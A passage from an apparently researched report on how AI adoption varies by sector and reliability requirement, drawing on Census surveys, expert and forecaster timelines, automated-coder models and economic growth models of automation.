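A few AI systems report on medical images without a doctor, but they take only the easiest cases. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports chest X-rays by itself if it finds them clearly normal. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72% for the radiologists' original reports, but it would have reported only 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself, leaving the rest to doctors.

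The reliability required of medical AI can be low. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In its main trial, it caught about 87% of patients with the condition and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Both figures are close to one nine (90%). That can be acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly, a later screening can catch a missed case, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination that year.

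Deployment in the four fields is broadly consistent with each task having its own reliability bar. AI works alone on routine customer questions, clearly normal X-rays and retinal screening, while people review most of its code and are supposed to review all of its legal work. Ranking whole sectors would have given the wrong order, because medicine had an authorised autonomous system years before language models answered customers in large numbers.

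### What the firm surveys count

The US Census Bureau publishes figures on AI use by firms every two weeks, but it changed its question in November 2025, so figures from before and after then aren't directly comparable. The Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, which includes writing emails and marketing. According to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the share of firms using AI was 10% under the old question in September and 17.3% under the new one in November. Most of that jump must come from the change in wording rather than a wave of adoption.

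Taken separately, both series rise gradually. The old one went from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, and the new one from 17.7% in January 2026 to 21.7% in July, according to the office-space company WeWork's *The New AI Divide*. In January, firms predicted 22.4% for July, a rise of 4.7 percentage points. In July, they predicted a smaller rise of 2.8 points over the next six months.

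These rates give a small shop and a large bank equal weight. Weighting firms by their number of employees better indicates how much work AI could affect, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that this raises the rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%. Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had completed its training programme found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026).

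None of these figures measures how much work AI does without review. The Census supplement comes closest. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs* reports that 10.1% of AI-using businesses had AI perform a task an employee used to do. That is about 2% of all firms, and in most of them AI had replaced only a few tasks. Even this figure probably overstates unsupervised work, because a person may still check the result.

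McKinsey's survey figures on AI agents don't show how autonomously the agents work. McKinsey defines an agent as a system *capable* of planning and carrying out several steps autonomously, whether or not anyone approves those steps, so a company with thousands of closely supervised coding agents would count as scaling them. In the survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Use within any single function is much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures as 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

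### Does the order of industries follow the cost of mistakes?

LendingTree's analysis of the Census data from May 2026 ranks 17 sectors, of which the table shows twelve.

| Sector | Firms using AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| Information (publishing, broadcasting, software) | 39.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.0% |
| Education | 34.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
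| Real estate | 24.4% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% |
| Manufacturing | 16.4% |
| Retail | 14.3% |
| Construction | 12.3% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8.4% |
| Transport and warehousing | 7.6% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 6.8% |

The share of a sector's work done with text and data on a screen fits this order much better than how much harm its mistakes can do. Health care uses AI more than twice as often as hotels and restaurants, though a wrong dose is far worse than a wrong table booking, and finance uses it more than twice as often as retail. Transport and mining, where mistakes can kill, are at the bottom, but they also consist largely of physical work.

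The order also predates today's AI. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) found that adoption by sector was generally consistent with a survey of AI use in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *AI Adoption in America*, which analyses the 2018 data, found that firms using AI in production also tended to use other new technologies, such as cloud computing and robotics. If the ranking barely changed while AI improved enormously, differences in how reliable AI must be for each sector probably didn't create it. Canadian firms show a similar pattern when asked only about AI use in production, with information, finance and professional services the top three sectors in both 2025 and 2026.

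Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. In May, 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 19% of those with fewer than five, and by July the rate among the largest information firms was 77%. Large firms can spread the cost of setting up a system over more work. Thompson of MIT FutureTech also stresses this advantage in Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026). Only about one firm in ten answered the winter survey, and the smaller subgroups are too noisy for fine comparisons. For example, AI use among finance firms with at least 250 employees apparently fell by ten percentage points in six months, while it rose by eleven in the next size group down.

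Firms that don't plan to use AI rarely mention reliability. In the Census supplement, 62% of them said AI didn't apply to their business, 13% said the technology wasn't mature enough, and 3% said earlier AI hadn't met their expectations. Larger firms cited immaturity more often. Some of the 62% may also have been judging reliability, since an owner who believes AI can't do the work may never ask how often it would fail. In interviews for *AI adoption among small businesses* (2026), the San Francisco Fed found firms that had decided against AI because of concerns about accuracy.

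Differences within firms look more favourable to the wave hypothesis. The Census working paper (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of firms using AI applied it to sales and marketing and 45% to strategy, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Writing and editing was by far the most common task. Someone usually reads a marketing draft before it goes out, so the AI that writes it doesn't need to be as reliable.

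Legal and compliance work is a better test than marketing because both involve text, but legal mistakes are expensive. Among firms that expected to use AI within six months, 32% planned to use it for legal and compliance work, compared with 15% for sourcing and purchasing and 8% for producing goods. Here too, whether the work involved text seems to have mattered more than the cost of a mistake, though lawyers presumably review most of the output.

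Success rates don't explain the ranking either. In the MIT study of workers' grades, AI did worst on legal tasks and best on installation and repair. Yet professional services firms, including law firms, use AI three times as often as construction firms. A repair company gains little from AI that writes excellent text, because text is a small part of its work.

### Medicine and "AI as Normal Technology"

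Health care's early use of AI is the hardest fact to explain with a simple theory of waves. Part of the explanation is that hospitals have plenty of work that doesn't require highly reliable AI. MIT Sloan attributes some of the sector's early adoption to planning operating-room schedules and automating billing codes, where a mistake wastes time or money. Physicians' use has also grown quickly, from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 in American Medical Association surveys, and much of it is for paperwork.

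Reliability alone doesn't explain why hospitals adopted predictive models. According to Brookings, 65% of US hospitals used them by 2023, but only 61% of those hospitals had evaluated them for accuracy. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they hadn't evaluated. A hospital can't enforce a reliability standard without measuring reliability, so these hospitals must have adopted the models for other reasons, such as trust in the supplier or the convenience of a tool that came with the records software.

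Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. They observe that institutions making high-stakes predictions about people mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods, because staff can understand and test them. Complex models often do worse in practice than in development. They cite a sepsis warning tool from the hospital records software company Epic that missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and experience of such failures to keep adoption slow, even if laboratory results improve quickly.

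The Epic example supports only part of their argument. It shows that good results in development may not carry over to hospitals. But many hospitals were already using the tool when the researchers tested it, so caution had not stopped them from adopting an unreliable system.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, and pointed to doctors who already consult chatbots. This is a fair objection to the claim that cautious professions are late to use AI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they are late to let AI act alone, since a doctor who asks a chatbot for ideas still makes the decision. The hospital and court records suggest that supervised use spread quickly even in professions with high standards, while unsupervised use stayed limited to narrow tasks.

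Patel, the podcast host, objects to the idea of slow diffusion. He argued in late 2025 that if AI systems could do what employees do, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, because software can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy an AI worker that has proved reliable. Low adoption would then be evidence that AI lacks abilities, not that institutions are slow. If he is right, lags will shrink as AI improves, and waves of adoption that now look blurred would become more distinct. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that the lags would persist even after AI had met every performance standard.

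### What adoption data cannot separate

The statistics so far can't settle that dispute, because surveys record when a sector adopts AI, but not when AI became reliable enough for that sector. For example, AI might become reliable enough for one sector in 2025 and for another in 2029. If firms took five years to adopt it in the first sector and one year in the second, both sectors would start using it widely in 2030, and their adoption curves could be identical.

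The likely causes of adoption also tend to occur together. Work done on screens is easy to hand to a language model, often easy to check, common in large firms, and well paid, so automating it saves more money. With only 17 broad sectors and several overlapping causes, no ranking can isolate how the seriousness of mistakes affects adoption. The barriers that firms report can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. In Canada, information businesses were the most likely to use AI and also the most likely to report privacy, regulation and cost as obstacles, probably because firms discover obstacles by trying to use it.

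Better evidence would come from firms that do the same kind of work at different stakes. An insurer might use one system to assess claims for $200 and claims for $200,000. If the insurer let the system settle small claims on its own years before large ones, differences in digitisation or firm size couldn't explain the gap. The insurer would also need to record how often the system erred in each group and which decisions a person reviewed, neither of which the public surveys cover.

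## What experts and forecasting models predict

Adoption surveys cover what firms have already done, so they are little help with sectors where AI isn't reliable enough yet. The evidence about those sectors is mostly forecasts. Few forecasters have said whether they expect successive waves of adoption or a single date, so readers have to infer the pattern by comparing the dates forecasters give for different milestones. Those dates depend heavily on how the question is worded.

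### Two questions with almost the same meaning

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will outperform humans at everything. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the fourth survey, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labour" will be possible, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply. In every round, respondents have put the second date decades later than the first. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

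The table gives the year in which the average respondent's probability reaches 50%. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2022 and 2023 figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 figures from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
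|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest round don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as a framing effect. The gap is a contradiction under the definition that AI Impacts actually used, but the review describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, a much easier milestone that would make a long gap quite reasonable.

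The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. People who got the occupation question had first answered questions about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for all occupations, while people who got the task question may have been thinking about AI progress in general.

In a reanalysis of the 2023 data that pools both questions, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 55 years between those dates measure uncertainty about when full automation will arrive, not the pace of automation. A forecaster who was sure that every job would become automatable on the same day, but didn't know in which decade, could give the same answers as one who expected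 sectors to follow each other slowly.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest round of its survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

### Dates for single tasks and jobs

Experts' forecasts for individual tasks and jobs span decades. In the 2016 survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to translate languages by 2024, drive a truck by 2027, work in retail sales by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website by 2028. They thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal and 27 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI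 beats humans at all tasks*.

Asking when AI will be able to do "every" job hides this spread, because the answer depends only on the slowest job. Suppose an economy has ten occupations whose dates are independent. AI has an even chance of being able to do all ten by a given year if it has about a 93% chance of being able to do each one. With 100 occupations, the figure is 99.3%. The date for all jobs can therefore be far later than the date for a typical job, but the two are close together if all the dates depend on the same breakthrough. Forecasters may disagree about the final date because they disagree about how closely progress in one occupation is tied to progress in the others.

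People's forecasts for their own jobs differ just as much. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and their own coworkers at the AI company Anthropic. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers thought the same of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff may know more about what is coming, or they may just be more enthusiastic about AI. But both groups could be right about their own jobs, in which case AI would take over much of the work at AI companies years before most other work.

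### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with an excellent record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

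In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Readers often overlook that these dates assume agreement before 2100. Without that assumption, someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give a 50% chance of agreement only by about 2057, because they would also see a 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century.

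Like the AI Impacts questions, this one covers every occupation in its set, so it gives one final date whatever the panel expects to happen before then. An AI system could also qualify while people still did a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and those might well be the tasks that require the highest reliability.

A looser definition of AGI gives a much earlier date. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. About half thought it requires a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, and the missing ability is holding back every sector, success rates could jump in all sectors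 at once.

The panel has also forecast METR's 80% time horizons for software tasks. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups expected a horizon of between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours, before the survey closed. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at METR's estimate of the pace since 2023. The experts' forecast of 2030 is therefore either based on a sharp slowdown or already out of date.

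The experts' answers imply that AI will reach 80% reliability on a day's programming about 20 years before AGI, though 80% is only 0.7 of a nine. They also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%, according to Portfolio. That forecast covers supervised use, which needs much lower reliability than AGI does. Overall, the panel expects AI to help with a fair amount of work fairly soon and to master all of it a generation later, which fits waves or a smooth curve better than a single early date.

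Another of the panel's questions shows how bundling milestones can shape a forecast. Panellists chose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, each of which described progress in several areas at once. Anyone who expected rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics had no good option. The institute first reported the result as the probability of each scenario, then corrected it after criticism. *Introducing LEAP* records that the average expert had instead predicted that 23% of the panel would consider the rapid scenario the closest match.

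### From time horizons to an automated coder

The strongest argument that the dates will bunch together comes from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasts centre on the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The original version of the group's model starts from METR's time horizons. The forecasters estimate how the horizon grows with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They then choose the horizon an automated coder would need, work out the effective compute that would produce it, and estimate when the leading company will have that much.

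The definition depends on what an employer would choose, not on a success rate, so a system that made frequent mistakes could qualify if other AI systems caught them cheaply. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up, which heavily affects the date.

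In August 2026, the group therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift of an automated coder, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

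Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put *u* at 2, *d* at 5 and *U* at 20. The table shows how much the answer changes with other values he considered for *u* and *d*.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. The low end of a METR study was 1.04, but METR thinks the study was biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The full model is more complicated than this formula because it lets the doubling time shrink as AI speeds up research, but the forecasters say the two give similar results.

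All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the inputs to all three, largely by judgement. They say they tried not to look at the results first but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November, Kokotajlo expected an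 "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The group's model forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they leave out pauses and regulation.

### How automated research could compress later dates

After the automated coder, the model's next milestone is an AI system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automated coders run more experiments, AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run, and the resulting algorithms produce better AI researchers. At two years per nine, going from 99% to 99.999% reliability adds three nines and takes six years. If this feedback loop made progress ten times as fast, it would take about seven months.

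Whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount needed for further progress. Suppose each doubling of AI capability requires *r* times as much research as the last, but also multiplies the research that AI can do by *s*. Each doubling then takes *r*/*s* times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.5 and *s* is 2, the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.8, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If *s* is only 1.25, the doublings take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI does more research each time.

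AI that matched top experts at all cognitive tasks would meet most of the reliability standards that employers base on human performance, and would meet them at about the same time. It might not meet standards far above human performance, such as those for aircraft systems. Even if it did, proving it would take years of operation.

The evidence that AI speeds up its own development is now fairly good. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic merges, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

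None of this shows that *s* is greater than *r*. If AI writes nearly all the code and progress has only doubled, other parts of research must be holding it back. For example, if writing code used to take half of a team's time, even instant coding would at most double the team's speed. METR's estimate comes from well-specified tests, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

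The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why research might not speed up much further. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. The report cites a pilot study by METR (2025), which asked only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether six years of AI progress could soon be compressed into two. The experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. The study predates the latest evidence from Anthropic.

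Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might lead to two waves of adoption instead of one date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on it. Work in a hospital ward has none of these advantages. Faster AI research would bring reliable AI to the ward sooner only if better general models could make up for the missing data.

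### Forecasting the gap itself

Most forecasters estimate a date for each milestone, so readers have to work out the gaps between them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A short gap would mean close to a single date for cognitive work.

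Davidson wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that a smaller amount would have been enough for the first 20% of tasks. The time between the two milestones is then roughly

tenfold increases in effective compute still needed / tenfold increases per year.

If full automation takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, the time between the two is six years when effective compute grows tenfold every two years, and three years when it grows tenfold every year.

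In Davidson's model, growth comes from higher spending, better chips and better algorithms, and all three speed up during the gap between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that can automate 100%. Investors start to spend much more once AI can automate about 6%, and AI then does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that the gap would last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

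If AI became reliable enough to deploy in two large groups of sectors three years apart, adoption would form two distinct waves only if the lags between reliability and adoption had a standard deviation of less than a year and a half. Lags have usually varied more than that, so Davidson's result suggests a single drawn-out wave of adoption for cognitive work, and physical work could follow much later.

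The model's weak point is the difference in effective compute between the two milestones, which nobody can measure directly. It also sets no standard for reliability. If the hardest tasks differ from the easy ones mainly in how reliably they must be done, the compute gap depends on how much compute each extra nine of reliability takes, and a system could spend years at 95% reliability on tasks that need 99.99%.

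### Which past forecasts were wrong, and how

Forecasters have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In AI Impacts' surveys, the predicted date for machines that can do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier over the next year and another five the year after. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

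The boldest forecasters have erred the other way, though by less. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in its 2025 scenario. The scenario was furthest off on how much attention the public would pay to AI, and its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 also seems to have failed. In both cases, the forecasters overestimated how fast the public and institutions would react to AI.

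Forecasters have mostly expected AI to be deployed sooner than it was, most clearly in self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne expected the first wave to include transport and office support, perhaps within a decade or two, but transport firms are still among the least frequent users of AI.

Differences in how reliable AI must be may explain both kinds of error. The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about tasks with a low reliability bar, such as winning a maths medal, which takes one good performance. Those that proved too fast were mostly about tasks with a high bar, such as running a driverless taxi service, which takes millions of safe trips. A forecaster who moved every date earlier because AI keeps beating expectations would be applying a lesson from the first kind of task to the second. However, this record consists largely of famous misses, and no forecast of when AI would reach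 99.9% on ordinary office work has yet reached its target date.

### What a community median can show

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events into a community median. Its best-known AI questions ask when a single system will pass a fixed list of tests. One question, on "weakly general AI", uses exams, conversation and a video game. A harder one also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Fixed tests make these forecasts easier to score than forecasts of a vague milestone like human-level AI, and changes in the median show how opinion responds to news. But a system can pass such tests in a demonstration, so the forecasts date capability, not reliability on the job or how long adoption will take.

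The difference between two medians is also a poor guide to the gap between two events. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely.

| Future | First milestone | Second milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2030 and 2041, are 11 years apart, but the gap is one year in two of the three futures and 11 years in none of them. Someone who compared only the medians would predict two distinct waves, while the forecaster thinks the milestones will probably arrive almost together. Asking for the gap directly avoids this mistake. Davidson did this, and Metaculus has asked how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligence.

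## What each shape would mean for output, wages and jobs

In a simple model, each additional task that AI takes over raises output by more than the one before. Suppose an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and workers start out spread evenly across them. AI then takes over a share *s* of the tasks at no cost, and the people who did them move freely to the rest. The same workforce now covers only 1 − *s* of the tasks, so output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its starting level.

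| Share automated | Output (start = 1) | Gain from the latest wave | Yearly growth with four years per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 25% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 33% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 50% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 5 | 100% | 18.9% |

The last waves of adoption add the most to output, even though each wave covers the same amount of work. If the sectors that need the most reliable AI are the last to adopt it, most of the gain in output will come only once they do.

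While some tasks still need people, labour is the only scarce input and earns all the income, so the average wage rises fivefold by the time AI does 80% of tasks. But when AI does every task, nobody needs labour and the wage falls to zero.

All of this depends on workers changing jobs. If they can't, the remaining tasks have no more people than before and output doesn't rise. With 60% of tasks automated, the 40% of workers who kept their jobs would earn 2.5 times as much, and the others would earn nothing.

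### When more of one task can make up for another

Few products need their tasks in strictly fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another, and is zero when proportions are fixed. Every task remains essential as long as *σ* is below 1.

If workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power 1/(1 − *σ*), as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If nobody moves, the power is only *σ*/(1 − *σ*), according to a formula Jones and Tonetti (2026) give in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

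| Share automated | *σ* = 0, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, workers move | *σ* = 0.5, workers move | *σ* = 0.3, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 2.07 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3.70 | 6.25 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 5 | 10.0 | 25 | 1.99 |

Easier substitution makes every wave add more to output, but the last waves still add the most. At a *σ* of 0.5, going from 60% to 80% multiplies output by four, while the first 20% raises it by about half.

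Nobody knows the right value of *σ*. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, which is a slightly different measure. They also warn that assuming AI is free and unlimited exaggerates the gain. If AI supplied only nine times the original input on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

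Moving workers to other tasks can matter as much as the technology. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free, which they put at a third of US output. With *σ* at 0.3, output would rise by less than 20% if nobody changed jobs. If all the freed workers and equipment moved to other tasks, it would rise by 78%, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula.

### Weak links and slow growth

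Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In their model of the whole economy, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Automation there also speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation.

Growth explodes in the model if a measure of feedback, Φ, is above 1. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) / 3%,

where 0.5% is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks, 3% is the initial growth of the economy, and *x* is the rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti tried two values of *x*.

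| Assumption about AI | *x* | Φ | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the pattern of US business since 1950 | 1.7% a year | About 1 | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Makes every sector improve like the computer industry | 4% a year | About 2 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

On the slow path, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. On the fast path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite result means that the model puts no limit on growth once the last weak links are gone, and is not a literal forecast.

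Both paths depend on a weak measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the main tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them by each date, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

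Firms in this model gain nothing on the day they automate a task, because they switch exactly when machines and people cost the same. The gains come later, as the machines keep improving. The same applies to a firm that adopts AI as soon as it is reliable enough to break even. But if a regulator requires higher reliability than that, AI may already be much cheaper than people when it gets approval, and output would jump. Waves of adoption would therefore be easier to see in the output of regulated sectors than in that of ordinary offices.

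People who expect fast AI progress mostly object to the role of the weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement about growth to this objection. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's argument but adds that AI could still advance rapidly and cause major changes during those years. Someone who thinks AI will meet every reliability requirement at about the same time is in effect predicting that the weak links will disappear together, which neither of the paths above allows.

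### When one bad task spoils the product

The same reasoning applies within a single job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the product's quality equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time between the tasks, and spending more time on a task raises its quality. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

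Suppose a job has five tasks, each with a quality of 1 when the worker splits the day evenly, and the quality of the whole job is the five multiplied together. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has a quarter more time for each of the other four, and their combined quality rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.44. Even a fairly poor machine then improves the whole job, as long as its quality is above 0.41.

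| Task handed over | Machine quality needed to improve the product |
|---|---|
| First | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.53 |
| Third | 0.74 |
| Fourth | 1.25 |
| Fifth | 5 |

The requirement rises because the machine has to compete with a worker who can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. This example considers only quality. Automating the fifth task would also save the whole wage, so the firm might accept a much worse machine.

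Partial automation can raise wages. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, contrasts radiologists, who do more than read scans and have become more numerous and better paid, with Uber drivers, whose wages would fall because AI could do the whole job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate job losses.

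Higher productivity can cut jobs or add them, depending on how much more customers buy. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that explains the model, gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and attracts enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

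The essay also argues that jobs with few tasks are most at risk. A firm has little reason to spend $10 million automating one task out of twenty if it still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but it has a strong reason if that task is the only one left. By this reasoning, truck drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants are far more exposed by the usual measures. In a comment below the essay, a reader points out that workers in complicated jobs could become steadily more valuable until firms can automate the last task, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. If so, AI could become reliable enough for one task after another in a sector for years before causing any layoffs, and the layoffs would then come all at once.

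### How small improvements trigger sudden reorganisation

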